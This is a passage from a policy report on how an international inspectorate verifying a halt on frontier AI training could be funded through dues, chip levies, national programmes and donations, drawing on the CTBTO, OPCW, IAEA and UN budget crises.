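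ARIA has paid for some work closer to what a halt needs. It commissioned *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which examines the kind of device that Ammann and Dalrymple want to build. ARIA also lists a project on privacy-preserving AI safety verification at the University of Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI companies might tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% for such a device in normal circumstances, and 5% if regulators required it. On a $31,000 chip, 1% to 2% is $310 to $620, a range that includes the $500 per chip in the high case. These percentages are a target for the designers and only weak evidence of what the device would cost.

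National programmes can also change direction suddenly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. The agency funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then cancelled this part of the programme in what it called a "strategic pivot" and turned to applications. A research funder has to be able to drop ideas that no longer look promising, but a halt would be hard to maintain if a partner dropped its support in the same way.

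Private investors have begun to pay for verification too. Lucid Computing, an American startup, closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). The company sells evidence, produced by the chip, of where an AI model ran. Its likely customers are organisations that have promised, for example, to keep data in the European Union, and can currently support that promise only with a contract.

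Thirteen million dollars is a large sum for such a small field, but it has to pay for much more than research on international agreements. Nexithon Technologies reports that the company has 15 staff, while Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports 50. The lower number fits better with a field of about 50 people worldwide.

Investors will want Lucid to build what customers buy. A bank might pay to prove that its data stayed in Frankfurt, but it has no reason to pay for a method of finding secret data centres. Investors will therefore fund only some of the tools a halt needs.

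Lucid's research arm also runs a testbed of servers with H100 chips, where a team of professional attackers tries to defeat the verification methods. A government pays the attackers, who control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is the source for this account, and Amodo is not a neutral judge because it works in the same field. Still, the arrangement is good because a company running its own tests would be tempted to make them easy.

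Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with spot checks on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. It is also studying power readings and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. According to Free Times, neither firm's method can detect training in a hidden data centre, and both rely on the goodwill of whoever is being inspected.

Amodo asks companies and governments to say which facts they most want to verify, since some tools can help verify only one of them. Answering is a cheap way for governments to help. A team that spends two years working out how to prove that a data centre runs an approved model will have wasted much of that time if the eventual agreement only limits the number of chips.

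### Would a rival trust the equipment?

Free Times reports that China remains sceptical of Western verification technology, citing a 2025 episode involving Nvidia. American lawmakers had proposed making exported AI chips report their location, and there was also talk of disabling chips remotely. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to control a device or spy through it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches.

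The regulator may have had other motives, since fear of American chips helps Chinese manufacturers. The proposal also differed from a halt because it would have let the United States monitor chips in China, to enforce export controls that China opposes, and given China nothing in return. Under a halt, Chinese inspectors would see into American data centres too. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that China would install a sealed American device in its most valuable buildings, and the United States is very unlikely to accept a Chinese one.

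The Institute for Progress concedes that the American government's involvement in its plan could reduce foreign confidence in the verification tools. It would prefer that other governments take part in the research, or at least be able to observe it, but thinks that starting quickly is probably more important.

National funding probably works for research on verification methods. Chinese scientists can repeat an American study of power readings with their own meters, so it hardly matters who paid for the first study. But a country that developed a finished device alone might spend years on something its rival refuses to install.

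Publishing the design would help. Ammann and Dalrymple want all of the work done in the open so that outsiders can test it and come to trust it. Petrie and Aarne propose a processor that anyone can audit and whose rules change only with the approval of parties named in advance. If the United States and China were both among those parties, neither could add a new restriction alone.

Their design also addresses the fear of a remote off switch. They argue that an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to verify what chips have done. It needs the power to disable a chip only if the agreement also requires guarantees about future use. A halt that relied on inspectors to report violations could leave out the off switch.

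An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To address this, the supplier can deliver more devices than the site needs and let the host choose some at random to take apart. The supplier then can't know which devices the host will examine. This would be easier with devices that technicians add to existing servers, because a joint or neutral manufacturer could make them. Building the device into the chip would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

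The simplest solution is for each side to install its own instruments, as in 1988. Two power meters on the same cable would cost very little, but duplicating the devices attached to every server would double the verifier's largest cost. Each host would also have to check the visitor's device for spying equipment. It therefore seems sensible to duplicate the cheap instruments and develop the expensive ones jointly.

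Governments could begin that joint work before any halt. The Institute for Progress suggests that the United States and China use their new AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or use a third party. It also wants an international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, to work on verification with non-members such as China.

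### What donations can pay for

Donors can sometimes act before governments are willing to. In 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site. Private donors paid for the project, which showed that American scientists could work next to the Soviet Union's most secret facilities while the two governments were still arguing about whether such monitoring was possible.

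Private donors could do the same for AI by paying American and Chinese researchers to test meters in a university data centre. They could also afford much of the early research, which is a small part of the total cost. Most foundations could not afford the monitoring devices, and the running costs would last as long as the halt.

Dues pay for the CTBTO's main work, and donations supplement them. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) describes the year's donations but doesn't give their value. Italy and the European Union paid for work on seismic stations in Indonesia, and two stations that had stopped sending data began again. These stations belong to a secondary group that host countries have to maintain themselves, many of them in remote parts of developing countries. Donations to an AI verification body might similarly pay for monitoring equipment in countries that have a few large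 data centres and little money to inspect them.

A Norwegian research foundation and the French atomic energy commission donated software that finds faults in the stations' data. France also lent the CTBTO a detector for training staff. It measures radioactive xenon, which can reveal a nuclear explosion. Canada promised radiation imagers and money to hire temporary staff for a 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia. The European Union paid for training, and eight countries received equipment that lets their own experts use the network's data.

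Most of these gifts improve a system that would exist without them, which is probably the best use of donations. Dues have to cover salaries first, so training and experiments are easy to postpone, and donors can fund them without reopening the budget. But donors choose what interests them. Governments like to give equipment made by their own laboratories, which the recipient then has to maintain, perhaps with spare parts from the same supplier. If equipment such as a detector is only lent, the lender can also take it back.

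Gifts from AI companies would be more awkward, because a company that paid for a testbed could favour devices that are cheap for it to install, even if they were easier to fool. American law lets private donors fund the prizes in government competitions, but the agency may not give them special consideration in return. An inspectorate could adopt the same rule, publish every gift and refuse money reserved for inspecting a particular country or company. Gifts from philanthropists would need scrutiny too, because Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether the research was neutral if most of the money came from Americans who had campaigned for a halt.

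Donated staff could be more useful than donated money, because so few people know how to do this work. In 2025 Australia, France, South Korea and Russia all provided experts or junior staff to the CTBTO. An AI inspectorate could likewise borrow people from national AI institutes, universities and companies, and might not find enough staff in its first year otherwise. But borrowed experts return to their employers, so a chip engineer on loan from Google should not spend six months inside Microsoft's data centres. Governments would also want strict limits on how each other's employees handle their companies' secrets. Borrowed staff could instead design instruments and train recruits, while people employed only by the inspectorate carry out the inspections.

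## How soon each source could pay

A donor can lend an engineer within weeks, but states might take half a year to pay their first dues, and companies might take even longer to pay a levy. These delays matter because a halt is probably most fragile at the start. If one side cannot check the other in the first months, it may assume the worst and resume training, and money that arrives afterward is too late to prevent that. Even with prompt funding, an inspectorate takes time to set up, because somebody has to train the inspectors and design, order and install the equipment.

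### Dues without a treaty

The nuclear test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has still not taken effect. If dues had depended on it taking effect, no state would have owed any so far. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

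The signatories avoided this by creating a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), every state that signs the treaty joins the Commission and owes yearly dues. These pay for salaries, meetings and the construction of monitoring stations. A state that has not paid within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote, which is stricter than the treaty's own rule.

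Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that delegates suspended the Commission's first meeting without a budget, although they had expected to approve up to $4 million for four months' work. The main dispute was over which countries would get the senior posts. Russia refused to approve the budget until the others agreed on this, and Iran blocked the final compromise because its delegates had no instructions to accept it. Some delegates questioned the urgency, since India's refusal to sign meant that the treaty was unlikely to take effect soon.

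Members tried again in March 1997. The draft decision in CTBTO's *Adoption of the Provisional Budget for 1996 and 1997* (1997) provided about $27.5 million for the rest of the year, including $12.6 million for verification, and asked states to pay within 30 days. The secretariat started work on 17 March, almost six months after the treaty opened for signature.

Building the network took far longer. Government experts meeting that April planned surveys of 55 sites in 1997, according to CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997). After three years, the Commission had completed about 60% of its site surveys and installed 15% of the network, by CTBTO's count. The first seismic stations it built entirely itself began sending data in April 2000, according to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Four Years Old* (2000).

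A station is certified once it meets all the technical requirements. The Commission had certified 11 of the planned 321 stations by the end of 2000 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2000*, 2022), and it certified another 23 during 2002 (CTBTO, 2022). By October 2011 it had "established", a looser measure, 285 of the 337 planned facilities, which include 16 laboratories (Scoop, 2011). It had 302 certified facilities in 2020 (CTBTO, 2022) and about 307 at the end of 2025, of which 293 were stations and 14 were laboratories. The Commission therefore built most of the network in its first 15 years and has added very little since 2020.

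### Why the stations took so long

A shortage of money explains some of the early delay. In 1997 the experts estimated that the remaining investment would cost $130 million to $140 million, but that year's budget had only about $8 million for the station network. They also could not agree whether to spend anything on the secondary seismic stations. Funding then grew quickly, and the 2001 budget was $83.5 million, with just over half for building or upgrading stations, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO PrepCom Meeting* (2000). Station spending at that rate would have covered the original estimate in three or four years, but the estimate proved much too low. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the cost of installing and upgrading stations since 1997 at $558 million.

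Many of the sites were difficult, including some in Antarctica and on remote islands, and each needed a survey before anyone could order the right equipment. In 2000, installation problems at sea delayed one underwater station, American export procedures held up software for the data centre by about three months, and the centre had trouble hiring software engineers.

National funding did not remove these delays. The 1997 plan listed a seismic station at Mina, Nevada, where the equipment was already available and installation would start that year with national money, but the Commission did not certify the station until July 2000.

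Host governments are probably the main obstacle now. According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, the Commission seeks a legal agreement with each state that hosts a station. Among other things, these agreements exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties. CTBTO reports that only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by the end of 2025. The Commission can certify a station without an agreement, but it had not started work on 13 stations. It credits political agreements, rather than extra money, for recent progress in countries where it had previously made little or none.

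Installation might be quicker during an AI halt. Data centres already have roads, power and network connections, and states would agree to admit inspectors as part of the halt. But some AI verification devices do not exist yet, whereas seismometers already existed in 1996. Devices that contain advanced chips might also need American export licences before inspectors could install them in China.

### A preparatory commission with a start date

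The preparatory commission for chemical weapons inspection had a more definite deadline. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the commission first met on 8 February, according to Stock in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, so no single country could hold it up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could have taken effect in January 1995 at the earliest. The OPCW records that a December 1993 report warned the convention's preparatory commission that an early start would strain its ability to buy and test equipment, set up a laboratory, and recruit and train inspectors. States took about two years past the earliest date to complete the ratifications, according to an OPCW spokesman interviewed by the Stanley Center. The 65th ratification, on 31 October 1996, set the start for 29 April 1997,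 according to the OPCW.

Postponing a deadline is expensive for an inspectorate that has already hired its staff. Inspectors hired for January 1995 would have waited 27 months before they had anything to inspect. The test-ban stations at least produced useful data without a treaty in force.

The chemical inspectorate had a firm date for its final preparations because its work started 180 days after the last ratification. The same notice would help a training halt, but developers could use those six months to start their largest possible training runs. A halt would therefore probably have to begin as soon as states agreed to it, and its inspectorate would have to do most of its preparation during the halt.

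### From a decision to the first payment

Before states can pay dues, they have to sign an agreement, create a body that can receive money, and approve its budget and scale of assessments, and the body has to bill them. The test-ban treaty's signatories took about seven months to get from signature to the first due date. AI negotiators could save time by attaching a first budget and a list of senior posts to the agreement, since those two items held up the test-ban Commission in 1996, but they could do little about legislatures that vote on spending only once a year.

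A levy takes longer because a legislature has to pass it and officials then have to decide who owes money on leased chips or chips owned through subsidiaries. Accurate bills would also have to wait for the chip registers, which owners would have 120 days to complete under the MIRI draft. Even before governments postponed the shipping charge, its supporters did not expect it to raise money until 2030. The American tariff on AI chips came into force much faster because the president used powers he already had.

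A national agency can sometimes move money within its existing budget in a few weeks. It can then pay its own laboratories immediately, while outside researchers have to apply for grants or contracts. ARIA gave teams three and a half months just to write full proposals. An agency that needs new money also has to wait for the legislature's yearly vote.

Donors have the fewest steps to complete before paying. Once a foundation's board has approved a grant and its staff have checked the recipient, an established research team can receive the money within weeks. A new international inspectorate could not accept a donation until it legally existed, so the first gifts would probably go to universities and non-profits.

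### Ways to cover the gap

States can pay early and deduct the money from later dues. The test-ban signatories did this in 1997, when they advanced money for the Commission's start-up costs. The United Nations had covered the first meetings, and the draft budget allowed the Commission to repay the UN about $470,000. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO, members can deduct what they paid the Commission from their dues to the permanent organisation if the treaty ever takes effect.

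The treaty also lets a state build or upgrade a monitoring station at its own expense in return for lower dues. The discount cannot exceed half of the state's dues in any year, but the state can spread it over several years. If the United States owed an AI inspectorate $110 million a year and spent $200 million on monitoring devices under a similar rule, it would need almost four years to recover the money at up to $55 million a year. If the halt lasted only two years, it would recover at most $110 million, so it would want the remaining credit to carry over into any later agreement. The inspectorate would also have less cash for salaries while the discount lasted.

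A new organisation's working capital fund, which covers late dues, starts empty, so each signatory could make a deposit when it signs. In the low case of the earlier estimate, $63 million would pay all the inspectors and analysts for six months.

Borrowing against a future levy is harder. If the halt collapsed, the levy might too, so a lender would charge for that risk or ask governments to guarantee the loan. A guarantee would remove the lender's risk, but governments would have to repay the loan if the levy failed.

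Seconded staff can start before any of this money arrives. Government experts did much of the test-ban Commission's early planning, and a prototype data centre in Virginia voluntarily kept processing data while the Commission built its own in Vienna. This help was valuable, but the Commission found it hard to replace. In 2000 it planned to take over some of the prototype's software but failed, partly because it could not fill its engineering posts and partly because the prototype centre asked to keep the work. An AI inspectorate should therefore agree at the outset when each seconded team will hand over its work.

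It should also train replacements early. The Commission ran six-month courses for future data-centre staff. By the end of 2000, five courses had trained 35 people, and the centre had hired 17 of them. An AI inspectorate would need 400 inspectors even in the low case.

### A schedule for a 24-month halt

The schedule below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the low-case costs from the earlier estimate and makes these assumptions:

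- The halt begins on the day that states sign it. They owe dues from then on, at $440 million a year, and the money arrives evenly from the start of month 7.
- A levy of $21.50 on each of 20 million installed chips raises $430 million in a single payment at the end of month 18.
- Inspectors and analysts cost $125 million a year from the first day. National agencies lend and pay all of them for the first six months.
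- Research and a test cluster cost $110 million, spread over the first year. Donors pay for one $30 million project and national programmes pay for the rest.
- The analysis centre costs $37 million in month 12. The verifier then buys $1 billion of monitoring devices, spread evenly over the second year.
- National programmes cover any remaining shortfall. The schedule leaves out repairs, intelligence work and costs to data-centre owners.

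The amounts are running totals, rounded to the nearest million dollars.

| Source | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dues** | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million: salaries from month 7 and the analysis centre | $660 million: salaries, the centre and $435 million of devices |
| **Levy** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $430 million: devices |
| **National programmes** | $17 million: borrowed inspectors and research | $103 million: inspectors, research and part of the test cluster | $142 million: inspectors for six months, two research projects and the test cluster | $277 million: the same, plus $135 million of devices |
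| **Donors** | $3 million: research | $15 million: research | $30 million: one complete research project | $30 million: the same project |
| **Total spent** | **$20 million** | **$118 million** | **$272 million** | **$1,397 million** |

National programmes and donors pay for everything in the first six months. The sum is small, but without it there would be no inspectors in month 4, when owners submit their first chip registers. Dues cover salaries comfortably from month 7 and leave about $120 million unspent at the end of the first year.

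Buying devices would use up that reserve in about two months. By month 18, just before the levy arrived, the verifier would be about $220 million short. A loan could cover most of the gap, and at 5% a year the interest would be under $4 million. But the verifier would then have to repay the loan from the levy, so borrowing would not reduce the $135 million that national programmes still have to find for devices.

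If legislators delayed the levy beyond month 24, national programmes would have to pay $707 million instead of $277 million. They would have to pay much more in the high case, where the devices cost $10 billion and the same dues and levy would raise only about $1.1 billion in two years.

The assumption that the devices are ready to buy after a year is probably the least realistic, since even the prototype that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would take three years. If research began only when the halt did, the halt could end before the verifier had any devices to install, even if everyone paid promptly.

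Governments that want the option of a two-year halt should pay for the research before they agree to one. Research and the test cluster account for just 8% of spending in this schedule, but only national programmes and donors are likely to pay for them that early.

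## Which arrangements survive budget fights

An inspectorate that gets its first payments on time still needs money every year after that. A payer can refuse to pay, pay late, freeze the budget or attach conditions to its money. Each does a different kind of damage, and one large payer can do several of these things at once.

In the 2000s the United States refused some payments to the CTBTO, delayed others and attached conditions, according to The Washington Times (2007). From 2002 it withheld about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections, because the Bush administration doubted the inspections would work. In 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million towards dues of about $23 million. Congress approved the $14 million, but the government did not send it in time. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million, and it lost its vote.

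The penalty seems to have done the United States little harm. Most of the political appointees who dealt with the treaty appeared unconcerned, and officials pointed out that the country would keep receiving data from the monitoring stations. The CTBTO warned that it could not finish the network without the American money.

### How a late payment stops inspections

Late payment can disrupt inspections even if the money eventually arrives. Salaries, rents and signed contracts fall due all year, and the UN cannot borrow to cover them, as its spokesman explained in PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026). A director who cannot borrow and does not know when the dues will come has to save cash for those bills. Travel, equipment and laboratory work are easier to stop, so inspections may cease while inspectors remain on the payroll.

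Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The remaining €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW had also used up an €8 million reserve.

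The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that planned operations would stop from 1 January if members did not pay very soon. The pause affects trips to Syria, where inspectors and the new government have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and are preparing to destroy them.

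Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that both donations were earmarked for purposes such as training and the Syrian missions and could not cover the general shortfall. Dallafior's pause even included some work that donors partly fund. Any plan in which dues pay the staff and donors pay for the rest risks the same problem, because donated equipment is of little use if nobody can travel to install it.

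### The IAEA in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid that year's dues, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Members also owed €124.2 million from 2025, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) called an unprecedented increase.

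APLN blames the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, roughly $250 million a year. If every other member paid on 1 January and those two paid nothing, the year's income would last until about 20 July. The agency would therefore run out of money if both countries waited until autumn to pay, even if neither refused.

The agency kept working past mid-August, so enough money presumably arrived, although it is unclear who paid. APLN still described the crisis as ongoing on 9 September. At the IAEA's annual conference later that month, Grossi said that inspectors had made only one visit in Iran in more than six months. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors, so the cash crisis did not cause the gap in visits.

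A similar scare occurred in September 2023. Members owed about €220 million, and Grossi warned that work might stop within a month, according to the Romanian report *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor* (2023). He said the agency had last been in that position in 1995. The large payers seem to pay eventually, and APLN believes the threat of losing their votes has prevented long defaults. But it adds that the uncertainty forces the agency to reschedule some work and cancel the rest.

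A government that is late with its dues may still give generously when it can choose how the money is spent. A July 2026 spending table in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* lists $95 million in US money for the IAEA from an account for voluntary contributions.

Delays could do more harm during a training halt, because three months without inspections would be long enough to complete a large part of a training run like GPT-6 Astra's.

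### The test-ban network and the American position

The United States, the CTBTO's largest payer, is behind on its dues again. According to the CTBTO, 104 states, including China and Russia, had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, and 20, including the United States, had paid in part. By late July 2026 the United States had paid nothing towards its 2026 dues. Its financial year starts in October, so this does not prove that it has refused to pay.

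*The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) says that the Trump administration does not support the test-ban treaty, and the president has threatened to resume nuclear testing. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported in October that two leading non-proliferation agencies faced limits on American funding, even though the State Department had said that they directly advanced national security. It is unclear whether the administration has decided to withhold its dues to the test-ban treaty's organization (CTBTO) or is only paying late. An AI inspectorate would have to plan for both withheld and late payments.

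In May the European Union noted that the CTBTO's collection rate had improved slightly since December, but asked the secretariat to share any contingency plans in case dues stayed unpaid (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026). Members have also frozen the CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027, and the EU worries about how this will affect the upkeep of the stations over time.

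### Frozen budgets

Under zero nominal growth, members keep a budget at the same cash amount each year even as prices rise. APLN traces the policy to the Geneva Group, a group of large, mostly Western payers that has met since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group pressed UN bodies to limit budget increases to inflation, and later it stopped allowing even those increases.

With inflation at 3%, a frozen budget buys 26% less after ten years. The OPCW had roughly that experience. Its director-general said in 2021 that, after a decade of lost purchasing power, the organisation could not maintain its programmes under another frozen budget. Members agreed to a limited allowance for inflation, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

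Equipment usually loses the most funding, because members notice a postponed repair less than an unpaid salary. In the low case of the earlier estimate, an AI inspectorate spends $125 million a year on staff and $104 million on upkeep. If members froze that total for five years while pay and prices rose by 3% a year, an inspectorate that kept all its staff could afford 30% fewer repairs and replacements by the end. It would look as large as before, but a growing number of its sensors would be broken or out of date.

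A freeze can happen even when most members know that it does harm. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, warned in May 2026 that a series of frozen budgets would eventually damage the IAEA's work, but the EU then supported another freeze "in the spirit of consensus". When members seek consensus, the one that wants to spend least has the most influence. A treaty could avoid this by raising the budget with inflation unless a majority voted against the increase.

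### Paying on conditions

In 2019 Russia and its allies tried to block the OPCW's whole budget for 2020 because it included a new team that identifies who is responsible for chemical attacks. Members passed the budget by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019).

Russia then withheld the part of its dues that would pay for the team. In 2023 its foreign ministry said it would continue to do so, together with several partners, according to *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Majority voting protected the team, although it could not make Russia pay. The MIRI draft requires consensus, so under it the same objection could have blocked the entire budget.

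The United States attaches broader conditions to its UN fees. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the country would keep using those fees "as leverage" for reform, according to PassBlue. A country that pays a large share of the budget for an AI agreement might use the same leverage to discourage challenge inspections on its own territory.

### Giving back money that never arrived

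The UN's own accounting rules have made its cash problem worse. They required it to credit unspent money against members' later dues, even when the money was unspent because the UN had never received it. Secretary-General António Guterres described this as having to "give back cash that does not exist", according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026).

Suppose an organisation has a budget of $100 million and a member that owes 22% never pays. It collects $78 million, so $22 million of the budget goes unspent. If it deducts that sum from all members' bills the next year, including the non-payer's, the bills total only $78 million. The same member again doesn't pay, so the organisation collects $61 million that year and, by the same process, $47 million in the third. Without the deductions, it would have collected $78 million every year.

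The UN entered 2026 with record arrears of $1.57 billion. It also had to return $300 million at the start of the year, according to *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (Mishra, 2025). To cope, Guterres proposed a budget 15.1% below the previous year's, with 18.8% fewer posts. *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (United Nations, 2026) reports that members owed the regular budget $2.8 billion by the end of April, including $2.04 billion from the United States and $429 million from China, and that about $1.3 billion is due to be returned in 2027 across the regular and peacekeeping budgets.

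Some members defended the rule. Eugene Chen, a former UN budget official, told PassBlue that governments feared a change would make non-payment seem normal. Governments that pay in full also tend to regard the returned money as theirs. China and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, proposed stopping only the returns that resulted from unpaid dues.

On 30 June the General Assembly agreed to change the rule for a four-year trial, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). The change could not replace the missing dues, and the UN still expected to run out of cash at the end of August. That month The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that the United States intended to pay part of what it owed. The payment would be less than 20% of the more than $4 billion the UN claimed in May,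 although the United States says it owes much less, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

An AI inspectorate can avoid the problem by returning only cash it has received and not spent. PassBlue reports that NATO and the OECD already do this.

### National programmes under the same test

A national programme's own government can cut off its money, though foreign governments cannot. The American financial year began on 1 October 2025 with a government shutdown. Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November with a stopgap law that continued foreign-affairs spending at the previous year's level until 30 January at the latest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs*. Stopgap money is enough to keep an established programme going, but a new verification programme would have no previous year's funding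 to continue.

Congress can protect a programme from a hostile president up to a point. The House bill for foreign affairs was 58.5% larger than the president's request, not counting cancellations of older funding. The final agreement in January also rejected major cuts, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee published a statement to accompany the law, which requires the government to make at least the listed amounts available for many programmes.

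Passing a budget does not guarantee that officials will spend it. In September 2026 President Trump tried to cancel $810 million that Congress had approved, according to CREW's *Three things you need to know about Trump’s “pocket rescission” proposal*. A pocket rescission is a request to cancel money so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress has to act. CREW, a watchdog group that often criticises the president, calls this illegal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* argues that the administration has kept withholding funds even though the courts and Congress's auditors have agreed that doing so is illegal.

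Verification has to compete with more popular spending. Inkstick's *Does Trump Really Care About Getting Rid of Nuclear Weapons*, a critical commentary, describes Congress moving money from non-proliferation programmes to weapons development. Funding for ARPA's seismic research was also cut deeply in the 1970s.

National programmes do have one advantage in budget fights, which is that a country that cuts its own programme suffers most of the damage. If the United States stopped paying for its checks on China, it could no longer check Chinese data centres, while China could still check American ones. A country's defence and intelligence officials therefore have a strong reason to oppose such a cut. Dues to an international inspectorate have fewer such defenders, because a government can hope that other countries will keep the inspectorate going.

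### Levies under the same test

A levy's proceeds need protection from legislators who want to spend them on something else. In 2013 Jamaica's government began taking 11.4 billion Jamaican dollars a year from the National Housing Trust, which collects contributions from workers and employers to pay for housing. The arrangement was meant to end in 2017, but the government extended it that year and again in 2020. In May 2026 the House of Representatives voted to continue it until 2031 (Jamaica Information Service, *House Passes Bill for Budgetary Support From NHT*, 2026), this time because of the cost of a hurricane.

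The Jamaican case seems a better guide to the danger than an open repeal. The government kept the housing fund and had a plausible excuse for each extension. If a verification levy passed through a national treasury, the government could treat it the same way, or the levy could end up as a balance that nobody could spend, like the American Nuclear Waste Fund.

Industry lobbying is more likely to weaken a levy than to end it, as with the cap on the American nuclear industry's reactor fees. The AI industry could also ask for relief when its income falls. A fixed-rate levy would already be raising less money because sales were lower, and it would raise even less if the government cut the rate.

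A levy that divides an agreed budget among chip owners would cope much better with a fall in AI revenue. In the low case, dividing running costs of $229 million among 20 million chips gives an annual charge of $11.45 per chip. If the owners of a quarter of the chips went bankrupt and stopped paying, the others would owe $15.27 per chip. A company in financial trouble that could still afford to run its chips could afford that charge too.

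A hostile government is the larger risk. If 70% of computing capacity is in the United States, as assumed earlier, an American order to stop paying the levy could remove most of its income at once. Compared with dues, the levy is less vulnerable to a legislature that forgets to pay or argues for too long, but more vulnerable to a president who wants to shut the inspectorate down.

### When a 22% payer withholds for a year

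If a member that owes 22% of the budget pays nothing for a year, the inspectorate loses about $50 million of its low-case budget of $229 million, or $4.2 million a month. If the other members pay in even monthly instalments, a reserve equal to one month's spending covers the shortfall for about 4.5 months (1 ÷ 0.22).

| Reserve at the start of the year | How long it covers the gap | What the inspectorate must still cut |
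|---|---|---|
| None | Not at all | $50 million (22%) |
| One month's spending: $19 million | 4.5 months | $31 million (14%) |
| Two months' spending: $38 million | 9.1 months | $12 million (5%) |
| 2.6 months' spending: $50 million | 12 months | Nothing |

The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, the level shown in the second row of the table. The European External Action Service (EEAS) supports the increase, but members have yet to agree on the details. An AI inspectorate with that reserve would still be $31 million short, which equals the yearly cost of 125 of its 400 inspectors, or 30% of its spending on upkeep. It would probably cut upkeep first, because trained inspectors are hard to replace.

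If dues also paid for new devices, the inspectorate could delay those purchases instead of cutting staff. The missing 22% of a $440 million budget would be $97 million, enough for devices on 1.9 million chips. About a tenth of the world's chips would therefore remain unmonitored for another year.

The timing of the cuts matters a great deal. An inspectorate with a one-month reserve that starts saving in January has to spend 14% less all year. If the director instead spends normally in the hope that the last payment will come, and the other members pay in full in January, the money runs out in mid-November, seven weeks before the year ends. The OPCW's year has been similar. With three-quarters of its dues and a reserve worth about five weeks' spending, it could have worked normally until early November.

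A second year would be harder, because the reserve would be empty and the inspectorate would have to cut the full 22%. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, is preparing for a similar shortfall. The United States normally provides 22% of the ILO's funding but was more than $173 million behind by November 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *ILO wracked by 'unprecedented' crisis* (2025). The ILO's head said the more likely of its two scenarios was a shortfall of up to 20% in 2026 and 2027.

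Other members might not fill the gap. Grossi, who is seeking to lead the UN, said in August that none of the organization's other main contributors had offered to cover the American share, and that many of them privately agreed with much of the American criticism.

### Four shocks compared

The table assumes that dues follow the UN scale and that the levy divides a yearly budget among chip owners, who pay the verifier directly. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has tested any of these arrangements on AI.

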